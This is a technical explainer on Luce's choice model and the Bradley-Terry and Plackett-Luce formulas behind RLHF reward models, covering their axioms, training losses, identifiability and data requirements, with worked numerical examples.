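# How far the theory of Luce's choice model carries over to reward models trained on human choices

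## What is Luce's choice model, and where does it enter a reward model?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers of language models use this number as a stand-in for human judgement. They ask people to compare responses, fit the reward model to the comparisons, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

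The raters in this procedure pick the better of two responses, pick the best of four, or put nine in order. Turning these choices into numbers requires an assumption about how people choose, usually a formula that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Each option has a positive weight, and the chance that a person picks an option is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options offered. Economists call the formula the multinomial logit (MNL) model. Its special case for two options is the Bradley-Terry model, and its extension to rankings is the Plackett-Luce model. Papers on RLHF mostly use those two names.

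The utility of a response is the quantity that drives people's choices in Luce's model, and the reward is the learned estimate of that utility. The choice set is the set of responses a rater sees at one time.

### From the axiom to the formula

Luce started from a condition on choice probabilities, and the weights follow from it. Take three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, and suppose that raters who see all three pick A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. What would they pick if C were missing? Write P(a, M) for the probability of picking a from the choice set M. Luce's Choice Axiom, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) state it in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, is then

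$$P(a, M) = P(a, M') \sum_{b \in M'} P(b, M)$$

for every smaller set M′ inside M that contains a. The chance of picking a from the full set equals the chance that the pick falls somewhere in M′, times the chance of picking a when M′ is all there is. A and B together take 0.9 of the picks, so the chance of A against B alone has to be 0.6/0.9, or two thirds.

The ratio form takes one more line. Let M be the full set of responses and let v(a) stand for P(a, M), the share of a when everything is on offer. As long as no share is zero, rearranging the axiom gives, for any smaller set S,

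$$P(a, S) = \frac{v(a)}{\sum_{b \in S} v(b)}.$$

Multiplying every weight by the same constant changes nothing, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 may as well be 6, 3 and 1.

Dividing the formula for a by the formula for b cancels the sum and leaves v(a)/v(b), which does not depend on S. The odds of A against B are therefore 2 to 1 whether or not C is present. This strong property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A fourth response D with weight 10 would take half of all picks and leave A, B and C with 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Each of them loses the same proportion, however closely it resembles D. The best-known objection to the model, the red bus and blue bus problem, starts from this result.

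Weights must be positive, while the output of a neural network can be any number, so it is convenient to take logarithms. With u(a) = ln v(a), the formula becomes

$$P(a, S) = \frac{\exp(u(a))}{\sum_{b \in S} \exp(u(b))}.$$

The utilities of A, B and C are then 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Adding the same constant to all three does not change any of the probabilities.

### What remains of the axiom when raters see only pairs

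For two options the formula shrinks to

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{\exp(u(a))}{\exp(u(a)) + \exp(u(b))} = \sigma(u(a) - u(b)),$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had it in 1929, well before Bradley and Terry's paper of 1952, and called the weights *Spielstärken*, playing strengths, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. In the example A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 3/4, and A beats C with probability 6/7.

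Luce's axiom places no restriction on choices when every comparison is between two responses. It relates a set to its subsets, and the only smaller sets inside a pair hold a single response, for which the condition is trivially true. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm make this point and give the condition that takes its place, the product rule of Luce and Suppes (1965). Under this rule, the odds of A against B, times the odds of B against C, must equal the odds of A against C. In this example, the odds are 2, 3 and 6, and 2 × 3 = 6. Equivalently, in three separate comparisons, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must equal the chance that all three results are reversed. Here the first chance is 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/7 = 1/14, and the second is 1/3 × 1/4 × 6/7 = 1/14.

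When only pairs are available, the product rule is the only restriction the model imposes. Ten responses make 45 pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model has to reproduce all 45 probabilities with nine free parameters. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as an example where it fails, because no set of scores can make rock usually beat scissors, scissors usually beat paper, and paper usually beat rock. Even a dataset of pairs that satisfies the product rule perfectly doesn't test IIA, because the people choosing never saw a third response alongside the two.

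Datasets that mix set sizes allow more tests of the model. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm give the example of a triple {a, b, c} together with the pairs {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}. Neither the axiom nor the pairwise product rule applies to these four sets. But if a beats d more often than b does, and people choosing from the triple pick b more often than a, no weights can fit the data. Their general version of the product rule covers such cases by requiring the product of the choice probabilities around any cycle of overlapping choice sets to be the same in both directions, whatever the sizes of the sets.

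### Rankings

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a string of choices. The rater picks the best response by Luce's formula, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and so on down. For K responses in the order a₁, a₂, …, a_K the probability is

$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \succ \dots \succ a_K) = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{\exp(u(a_j))}{\sum_{l=j}^{K} \exp(u(a_l))}.$$

With weights 6, 3 and 1 the six possible rankings come out as follows.

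| Ranking, best first | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6/10 × 3/4 | 0.450 |
| A, C, B | 6/10 × 1/4 | 0.150 |
| B, A, C | 3/10 × 6/7 | 0.257 |
| B, C, A | 3/10 × 1/7 | 0.043 |
| C, A, B | 1/10 × 6/9 | 0.067 |
| C, B, A | 1/10 × 3/9 | 0.033 |

A ranks above C in the first three rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.857, the same 6/7 as before. So under this model, the probability that a ranking places one item above another is the Bradley-Terry probability for that pair.

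The step from choosing to ranking needs a further assumption, though. *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*, by Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen, describes the Plackett-Luce family as a consequence of the Choice Axiom together with a separate Ranking Postulate. A small calculation shows that the postulate makes a difference. Suppose a rater ranks by repeatedly throwing out the worst response, with weights for "worst" that are the inverses of 6, 3 and 1. The odds for every pair are unchanged, but the ranking A, B, C now has probability 0.444 instead of 0.450. The gap is tiny here, but it means that someone who ranks by elimination follows a different model from someone who ranks by selection.

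### The same formula from random utilities

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people choose inconsistently because their impression of each option fluctuates. In his model, each impression is a fixed value plus a random error, and people pick the option with the strongest impression at that moment. Models of this kind are called random utility models. Thurstone took the errors to be normally distributed. Luce's formula results if the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution (also called the double exponential), for which the probability of an error below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

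The proof is short, and Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, sets it out, crediting the result to Holman and Marley. A Gumbel error X has the same distribution as −ln Y, where Y is an exponential waiting time with mean 1. The total impression of an option is then u + X = ln v − ln Y = ln(v/Y). The option with the highest v/Y is the one with the lowest Y/v, and Y/v is a waiting time for an event that happens at rate v. So the choice is a race. Picture three bells that ring at random, A's six times a minute on average, B's three times and C's once. The chance that bell i rings first is

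$$\int_0^\infty v_i e^{-v_i y} \prod_{j \ne i} e^{-v_j y}\, dy = \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j},$$

and for A that is 6/10. If everyone waits until all three bells have rung, the order of first rings is a Plackett-Luce ranking.

Yellott showed that whether the errors must be Gumbel depends on how many options people see at once. With pairs, only the difference between the two errors matters, and the model matches Luce's exactly when that difference follows the logistic distribution. Gumbel errors have logistic differences, but so do some other errors, none of them very natural. With three or more options, and choice data for every pair and every larger set, Gumbel errors are the only independent, identically distributed errors that reproduce Luce's model. Pairwise comparisons alone, however many, therefore cannot show that the errors are Gumbel, just as the product rule for pairs does not guarantee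 IIA for larger sets.

This theorem depends heavily on the errors being independent. A rater in a generous mood may think better of every response on the screen, and that shared part of the error cancels out of each comparison, so it doesn't affect the choices. Yellott concludes that without independence, the error distribution can't be worked out from choices.

He also gave a reason to single out the Gumbel distribution that does not start from Luce's axiom. If someone is offered coffee, tea or milk, and then ten identical cups of each, it seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among Thurstone's models with independent errors, only the Gumbel one guarantees this for any number of copies, as long as every drink has the same number. It does so because the largest of k Gumbel errors is also a Gumbel error, shifted up by a constant that is the same for every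 drink.

### Wavering raters or differing raters

The derivation doesn't specify where the errors come from. They may vary within one person, who would pick A today and B tomorrow, or between people whose own rankings never change. If 45% of people always rank the three responses A, B, C, another 15% always rank them A, C, B, and so on down the table above, then a person drawn at random chooses from any choice set with exactly Luce's probabilities. Between B and C, for instance, that person picks B with probability 0.450 + 0.257 + 0.043 = 0.75.

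Single choices from anonymous raters can't distinguish these two situations, however many are collected, because the formula is the same in both. If raters waver around one shared utility, A is the best response and a vote for B is a mistake. If raters have different utilities, 40% of people prefer a response other than A and aren't mistaken. People who fit one reward model to everyone's choices usually adopt the first reading. Under this shared-utility assumption, all raters have the same utilities, and differences in their choices are independent noise.

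Agreement rates also don't show whether individual raters choose randomly or hold fixed opinions that differ. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that the raters who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, that figure would fit raters who each independently pick the better response with probability 0.84. It would equally fit raters with fixed opinions who split 84 to 16 on every pair. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that once raters differ, the logit formula becomes an assumption about social choice, and that the fitted score is not a neutral "human preference" because it depends on whose comparisons were used and on the loss function.

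### Luce's independence and Arrow's

Papers on human feedback use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for both Luce's condition and a different one from social choice theory, introduced by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Luce's condition concerns the probabilities with which people choose from different sets. Arrow's applies to voting rules, which combine many people's rankings into one, and requires the collective order of A and B to depend only on how each voter orders A and B, not on where they rank C.

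In an election with three candidates, the Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. The two voters then change their ranking to B, A, C. Both still prefer B to A, but A now wins with 8 points to B's 7, so the Borda count breaks Arrow's condition. Luce's condition does not apply here, because the example contains no choice probabilities and the set of candidates never changes.

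In reward modeling, the two conditions are easy to confuse because both are relevant. Luce's IIA concerns whether a rater's odds between two responses shift when a third appears. Arrow's concerns whether the fitted ranking of two responses can flip because raters changed their views of a third, a question that arises even if every rater satisfies Luce's IIA exactly.

### How the formula becomes a training objective

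The standard method has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example responses so that it follows instructions. They then collect human choices between its responses and fit the reward model to those choices. Last, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses with high rewards.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out the second step for simulated robots and Atari games, where people compared video clips one to two seconds long. They identify their formula as the Bradley-Terry model and as a special case of the "Luce-Shephard choice rule". To fit it they minimised the negative log-likelihood, that is, they looked for rewards under which the recorded choices were as probable as possible. For a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, the pairwise loss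 with reward function r is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

If A has a reward of 1.79 and B has a reward of 1.10, a rater who prefers A adds 0.41 to the loss, and one who prefers B adds 1.10. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the total loss across the dataset.

Christiano and colleagues modified Luce's formula by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, since people make some mistakes even when one clip is far better. This caps every predicted probability at 95% and breaks the product rule. In the running example, the odds become 1.86 for A against B, 2.64 for B against C and 4.6 for A against C, but the product of the first two is 4.9.

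If the rater names the best of K responses (winner feedback), the loss comes straight from the MNL formula:

$$-\log \frac{\exp(r(x, y_w))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(r(x, y_j))}.$$

Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, collected choices of this kind among four responses at a time, so that raters gave more information for each prompt they read. The terminology is loose. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), for example, calls the same winner formula Plackett-Luce, although the formula involves no ranking.

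If the rater ranks all K responses (ranking feedback), the reward model can be fitted in two ways. The first uses the full Plackett-Luce probability of the ranking. Its negative logarithm is a sum of losses, one for each choice of a winner from the responses not yet ranked. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu et al., 2023) analyses this loss. The second, rank-breaking, splits the ranking into all the pairs it implies and fits them as if they were independent comparisons. For example, the ranking A, B, C becomes A over B, A over C and B over C.

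InstructGPT used rank-breaking. Ouyang and colleagues had raters order between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and averaged the pairwise loss over them:

$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

They first shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, but the reward model overfitted after a single pass because pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated. Keeping each prompt's pairs together in one training batch fixed the overfitting and took less compute, since the network had to process each response only once.

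However the pairs are batched, they remain dependent. Three independent comparisons among A, B and C would form a circle one time in seven (1/14 for each direction), but a ranking never contains a circle. For the ranking A, B, C, the product of the three pairwise probabilities is 0.429, while the Plackett-Luce probability is 0.450. Rank-breaking therefore maximises a close approximation to the likelihood of the data.

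For the last step, Ouyang and colleagues trained the policy π to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right],$$

where π_ref is the fine-tuned model from the first step. (They sometimes added a term for ordinary text prediction.) The second part, the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, holds the policy near its starting point, where the reward model has seen data and its numbers are more likely to mean something.

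With this penalty, the policy that exactly maximises the objective gives each response its starting probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If A, B and C begin equally likely, their probabilities become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with β = 1, and 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 with β = 0.5. The policy therefore depends on the sizes of the reward differences as well as the order of the rewards. Those sizes come from the assumption that choice probabilities follow Luce's formula. If that assumption is wrong, the policy can be distorted even when the reward model ranks every response correctly.

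### Current practice

Most developers who train reward models still use the pairwise loss. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition, calls the Bradley-Terry reward model the most common kind and describes several modifications, none of which has become standard. The Starling models of 7 and 34 billion parameters used the K-wise Plackett-Luce loss. Meta added a margin to the pairwise loss for Llama 2, so that a strongly preferred response needed a larger lead in reward, and removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Direct Preference Optimization, which is widely used, has no separate reward model, but its loss is still the Bradley-Terry likelihood, with the reward expressed through the policy's own probabilities.

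Two other developments limit where the formula is used. Many developers now have a language model compare responses in place of a human, either to produce preference data or to replace the reward model, though Lambert finds that such judges tend to score below dedicated reward models on reward-model benchmarks. And for mathematics, code and other tasks where a program can check the answer, developers train on the result of the check, with no choice model involved. They leave largely style and other qualities that are hard to quantify to preference training.

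## What can choices reveal about utilities if the model is right?

Suppose that raters choose exactly as Luce's formula describes, and that a developer has collected enough choices that the choice probabilities are no longer in doubt. These probabilities determine some facts about the utilities but not others. A quantity that they determine is called identifiable, which means that two different values of it could never produce the same probabilities. If a quantity is not identifiable, collecting more choices of the same kind will not reveal it.

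### Shift and scale

Adding the same constant to every utility changes no choice probability, so only the differences between utilities are identifiable. Statisticians fix the constant by convention, for example by making the utilities sum to zero.

When raters compare only responses to the same prompt, a different constant can be added to the rewards for each prompt without changing the predicted choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a cooking question and subtracting 20 from the reward of every answer to a coding question would give an equivalent reward function, so a higher score for a cooking answer is no evidence that it is better than a coding answer.

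These constants do not change the best policy. Under the KL penalty, that policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. Replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) + f(x) multiplies every product by exp(f(x)/β), which the rescaling cancels. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) depends on the same cancellation. Solving for the reward leaves a term containing the rescaling factor, a sum over all possible responses that has too many terms to compute. But that term depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of every comparison between two responses. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) also uses this freedom. It splits the true reward into a part that depends on the response and an unknown part that depends only on the prompt, and requires only that the reward model be able to represent the first.

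The scale of the reward does not cancel. Doubling every reward turns r/β into 2r/β = r/(β/2), so it has the same effect as halving the penalty, as in the earlier step from β = 1 to β = 0.5.

Under the MNL model the scale is identifiable, because the gap between two utilities is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one response over the other. But this gap is measured in units of the raters' error size. If raters become careless and their errors double, every fitted gap halves, and the policy stays closer to its starting point even though no response has become less valuable. Developers can correct a uniform change by tuning β, but not a difference in care between prompts, because the same β applies to all of them.

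### Which responses the data connect

The comparison graph has a dot for each response and a line between any two that a rater has compared. The utility gap between two responses is identifiable if and only if a path in the graph connects them, in which case it is the sum of the gaps along that path.

Suppose raters compare four responses only in two separate pairs. A beats B in 20 of 30 comparisons, and C beats D in 30 of 40. The best-fitting weights make A twice as strong as B and C three times as strong as D, but the data don't determine whether A or C is best. Weights for A, B, C and D of 2, 1, 3 and 1 fit exactly as well as 2, 1, 30 and 10, or 2, 1, 0.3 and 0.1. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that when no comparisons link two groups, doubling all the weights in one group leaves the likelihood unchanged.

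Now a rater compares B with C once and prefers C. The graph is connected, so unlimited data on these three pairs would determine every gap. But this single result gives no usable estimate of the gap between B and C. The probability of C beating B keeps rising as the weights of C and D grow together, and the other 70 results don't limit that growth, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite.

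Zermelo in 1929 and L. R. Ford in 1957 found the exact condition for a finite, unique estimate. However the items are split into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states this equivalently: if arrows are drawn from winners to losers, there must be a path from any item to any other. When the condition fails, some fitted win probabilities can be exactly 0 or 1, as Butler and Whelan show in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. The condition depends on who won, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) observes, so it can't be checked from the comparison graph alone. A penalty on large utilities guarantees a finite estimate whatever the results, but when the condition fails, the penalty determines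 how far apart the two groups end up.

If raters compare B and C ten times and C wins six, the condition holds. C is then 1.5 times as strong as B, and the four weights are 2, 1, 1.5 and 0.5. The model predicts that A would beat C 57% of the time, although no rater has compared them. This prediction depends heavily on those ten comparisons. If C had won seven of them, its weight would be 2.33 and it would rank above A.

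### Rewards that depend on features

A reward model does not give each response a separate utility. It computes the reward from features of the prompt and response, and in the simplest case the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ is a known list of features and θ a list of weights to be learned. The probability that y₁ beats y₂ is then

$$\sigma\big(\theta \cdot (\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2))\big).$$

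The choices therefore reveal θ only in directions that the observed feature differences span. Suppose the features are accuracy and length, and the more accurate response in every pair is also longer, with a feature difference of (1, 1). Raters' choices then determine only the sum of the two weights. Weights of (2, 0), which reward only accuracy, fit exactly as well as (0, 2), which reward only length. If the more accurate response in a new pair is instead shorter by the same amount, its utility is 2 higher than the other response's under the first weights and 2 lower under the second.

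The comparison graph is the special case in which each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others. Comparisons of A with B then determine only the difference between their weights. The data therefore determine the weights in each separate piece of the graph only up to a constant added to all of them.

*Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) notes that when utilities are linear, shared features can connect pieces that no comparison connects. Give the earlier responses A, B, C and D the features (2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 1). Comparisons between A and B fix the first weight at 0.69, and comparisons between C and D fix the second at 1.10. The strengths are then 4, 2, 9 and 3, so C beats A 69% of the time, even though no comparison links the two pairs. This result assumes that the same two weights apply to all four responses and that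 the features leave out nothing that affects utility.

### From observed differences to good policies

Offline learning means training a policy on a fixed dataset, without collecting more choices along the way. Here the theory does not need every direction of θ, only the directions that matter for the best policy. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* bounds the utility that a cautious policy loses by the error of the fitted reward times the factor

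$$\left\| (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2} \big( \mathbb{E}[\phi(x, \pi^*(x))] - v \big) \right\|.$$

Σ is the average outer product of each observed feature difference with itself, λ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible, π* is the best policy, and v is a reference point, such as the most common feature vector in the data. The factor is small if raters have seen many differences in the direction from v to the best policy's responses. If part of that direction never appears in the differences they have seen, the factor grows without limit as λ goes to zero. The coverage condition is that the factor stays bounded.

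Coverage is measured from a reference point because choices reveal only differences in utility. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both, so it can't affect which one is better, and the data never determine its weight. Coverage of the first response therefore looks arbitrarily bad when measured from zero, but it is fine when measured from the second response, because the difference between the two doesn't depend on that weight.

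The same paper shows that a policy can fail if it always picks the response with the highest fitted reward. In a constructed problem with four responses, this greedy policy loses at least 0.1 in utility on average, however many comparisons are collected. A response that raters have rarely compared can get a high fitted reward by luck, and the greedy policy will choose it. The cautious policy scores each option by the lowest reward consistent with the data, and its loss shrinks as the data grow. In practice, the KL penalty serves a similar purpose.

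DPO needs data that cover more responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) distinguishes global coverage, where the data cover the responses of every policy, from partial coverage, where they cover those of the best policy. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO has no guarantee under partial coverage. A policy's implied rewards can be accurate on the data while the policy still puts probability on responses that the starting model would never produce, which makes its KL penalty infinite. Standard RLHF avoids this by computing the penalty on the policy's own responses during training. Collecting new comparisons from the improving policy also widens coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that learners who sample only from the starting model can face an exponentially larger overhead.

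### When raters see each response only once

The classical theorems suit a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of competing language models. Fang and colleagues list one of its datasets as having 136,000 comparisons among 53 models, about 5,000 per model. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which developers use for reward modeling, has 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses.

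Each response in the second dataset thus appears about once. If every response had its own utility, the graph would split into 160,000 separate pairs, each with a free constant. The estimated utility gap within each pair would also be infinite, because one response won the only comparison. The classical results therefore give no information about these rewards or about responses that raters have never seen.

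Reward modeling depends on the assumption that similar responses have similar rewards. A neural network trained on a comparison in which a clear explanation beat a muddled one will score other clear explanations highly. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes how this smoothness also keeps reward differences finite, since a network can't push the rewards of one pair infinitely far apart without affecting those of similar responses. The rewards still depend on which responses raters compare. If they compare poems only with poems and code only with code, their choices provide no basis for the difference in reward between a poem and a program.

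Gaps learned in this way are rough. *ResponseRank* tested whether more direct evidence of their size would help, using MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements per pair. It trained a reward model to give larger gaps to pairs on which the raters agreed more, and this model scored 3 percentage points higher on the RewardBench 2 benchmark than one trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Response times, another possible sign of how strongly people prefer one response, did poorly, perhaps because raters also had to fill in other fields.

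Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, replace the classical theorem with one for neural networks. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of a known embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a prompt and response. They also assume that very lopsided pairs are rare, that the network's weights are bounded and mostly zero, and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. With enough comparisons, the predicted probabilities then approach the true ones, and the learned reward approaches the true reward up to an additive constant. If every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, there must be a separate constant for each prompt, because the network could add any smooth function of the prompt to the reward without changing its predictions.

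The theorem constrains small utility gaps more tightly than large ones. A predicted probability of 0.51 instead of 0.50 changes the gap by 0.04, while 0.99 instead of 0.98 changes it by 0.70. The theorem also covers only most of the embedding space from which the comparisons came, so it gives little assurance about new kinds of responses that the policy later learns to write.

### Is the correct order enough?

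Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate gaps between rewards. If developers use it to pick the best of several responses, any increasing transformation of the true reward leads to the same pick. For this use, the model needs only what they call order consistency, which means that whenever one response has a higher true reward than another, it also has a higher learned reward. The Bradley-Terry loss trains the model to get both the order and the probabilities right, which may be harder than necessary.

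The argument holds for picking the best of a sample but not for training with a KL penalty. A reward model that returned the weights 6, 3 and 1 for A, B and C, instead of their logarithms, would keep the order, so the best of any sample would stay the same. But with β = 1, the trained policy would put 95% of its probability on A instead of 60%.

The formal guarantee for order is also weak. It assumes that raters make fewer mistakes on larger gaps and that the model agrees with nearly all the labels. With both of its error allowances set to 0.1, the model must match 99% of the labels, and the theorem then guarantees the correct order for at most half of the pairs. Human labels are rarely consistent enough for a model to match that many. If InstructGPT's raters judged independently, no model could match a randomly chosen one of them on more than about 84% of pairs. The simpler version of the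 argument still shows that, with unlimited data, the ordering that matches the most labels is the true one, as long as the better response wins more than half the time.

Sun and colleagues train an ordinary classifier instead of using the Bradley-Terry loss. The classifier treats every preferred response as a positive example and every rejected one as a negative example, ignoring which responses were paired. Its log-odds of "positive" serve as the reward. They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning) and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They took the labels from existing "golden" reward models instead of people and added errors to them. The new reward models were small networks or decision trees on fixed embeddings. Sun and colleagues measured how much the golden reward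 rose when each new model picked the response it scored highest out of 500.

The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models across datasets of 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Their performance also fell less as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%, though the Bradley-Terry models did better when that share was below 10%. These results support the claim that the Bradley-Terry loss isn't essential for picking winners. The experiments didn't test a policy trained with a KL penalty, where the gaps between rewards matter.

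### Comparisons across prompts

The formula also applies when the two responses answer different prompts. A comparison across prompts works like the bridge between B and C, and enough of them would reduce the many free constants to one. The constants cancel in the policy, so this reduction doesn't affect it, but Sun and colleagues found a different benefit of comparing across prompts.

Two answers that one language model gives to the same prompt are often about equally good, so raters make many mistakes when comparing them. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In a calculation with normally distributed rewards, raters label 67.5% of pairs correctly, and 77.8% if the variance of the rewards is four times as large. Comparing answers to different prompts provably improves the average accuracy of the labels if the rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked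 distribution of the same shape and if accuracy rises at a diminishing rate with the difference in reward.

In the experiments, 40,000 comparisons across prompts produced better reward models than 40,000 within prompts. The advantage was greatest when the two responses to each prompt were the middle two of ten by golden reward. In that case, the reward model often learned nothing useful from comparisons within prompts. The advantage mostly disappeared when the two responses were the best and worst of the ten. Randomly drawn pairs had gaps in golden reward close to those of the middle two, so pairs this difficult to learn from are probably typical.

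It is less clear that the result would hold with people. A golden reward model gives every response a score, so comparing a recipe with a legal explanation is as easy as comparing two recipes. The simulation assumes that this is equally easy for people, and that their errors depend only on the difference in utility. Also, if the golden model was trained on comparisons within prompts, as is usual, the differences between its scores for different prompts are partly arbitrary.

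### What the logistic curve adds

A link function turns the gap between two utilities into a choice probability. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function, and Thurstone's model uses the normal distribution. A third possibility is a linear link, where the probability rises in a straight line with the gap. For each link, the table shows the gap that corresponds to a given win probability, as a multiple of the gap for a response that wins two thirds of the time.

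| Win probability | Logistic | Normal | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 3.17 | 2.98 | 2.40 |
| 0.99 | 6.63 | 5.40 | 2.94 |

The links differ mainly when one option is much more likely to win. Repeated comparisons can in principle distinguish them, because only the logistic link satisfies the product rule for every set of utilities, but this takes a lot of data. If A beats B with probability 2/3 and B beats C with probability 3/4, the logistic link predicts that A beats C with probability 0.857 and the normal link predicts 0.865. Telling these apart would take about 7,000 comparisons of A with C, even if the other two probabilities were known exactly. In a typical preference dataset, raters judge each pair once.

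Choices reveal less about utilities if we don't assume a particular link between utilities and choice probabilities. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) shows that if the distribution of the errors is unknown, choices leave the scale of the utilities undetermined as well as the shift, and without further conditions may not even distinguish some utility gaps from each other.

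A similar problem arises if a reward model learns how much opinions about each response vary, because doubling all the rewards and standard deviations leaves every pairwise probability the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) solves this by adding two absolute judgements, such as whether a response is acceptable and whether it is excellent. Each gives the probability that the response's utility exceeds a fixed threshold, and the two probabilities together determine the utility's mean and standard deviation.

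The order of the responses depends less on the choice of link. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) notes that for any symmetric, strictly increasing link, ranking items by their average win probability against all the others gives the same order as ranking them by utility. Counting wins is therefore enough to recover the order if all items face the same opponents.

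When comparisons are spread unevenly across pairs, assuming the wrong link can reverse the order of two responses even with unlimited data. Suppose the true link is a straight line, so the probability of choosing one response over another is one half plus the gap between their utilities. A beats R 90% of the time, B beats S 70% of the time and S beats R 75% of the time, and raters compare no other pairs. The true gaps put A 0.40 above R and B 0.45 above R, so B is better. The logistic link puts A 2.20 above R and B only 1.95 above R, so A comes out ahead. Reward models constantly combine comparisons in this way, because raters compare each response with only a few others.

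If no utilities fit the choices under any link, even which group of responses is preferred on average can depend on how one measures it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses in two groups, where the preferences form a cycle. The average log-odds favour the first group, largely because one of its responses beats one rival 98% of the time. But the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are lower on average for that group.

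These errors can carry over to the policy. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) reports control experiments in which the true link was linear but most of the learning methods assumed a logistic one. Most of those methods did markedly worse than when the true link was logistic. The paper's own method, which uses only the sign of the estimated preference between two policies, did about as well with either link.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, goes further by leaving the link unrestricted. Kallus assumes that choices depend on the policy through a single number for each pair, and that the policy class contains the best policy. Kallus proves that, under these conditions, the learned policy approaches the best one even when the data do not identify the reward.

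## How many choices are needed, and does ranking more responses at once help?

Estimates of identifiable utility gaps from a real dataset have standard errors, which would disappear only with unlimited data. Some gaps take far more choices than others to measure with the same precision.

### The information in one comparison

If the better of two responses wins with probability p, each comparison provides Fisher information of p(1 − p) about the gap between their rewards. Fisher information measures how sharply the likelihood peaks around the true gap. After n comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)).

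| True utility gap | Better response wins | p(1 − p) | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | about 550 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 3,760 |

For a gap Δ, 1/(p(1 − p)) equals 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ), so the last column grows exponentially. The worse response wins about once in 150 comparisons at a gap of 5 and about once in 400 at a gap of 6, so telling these two gaps apart takes enough comparisons to observe those rare wins.

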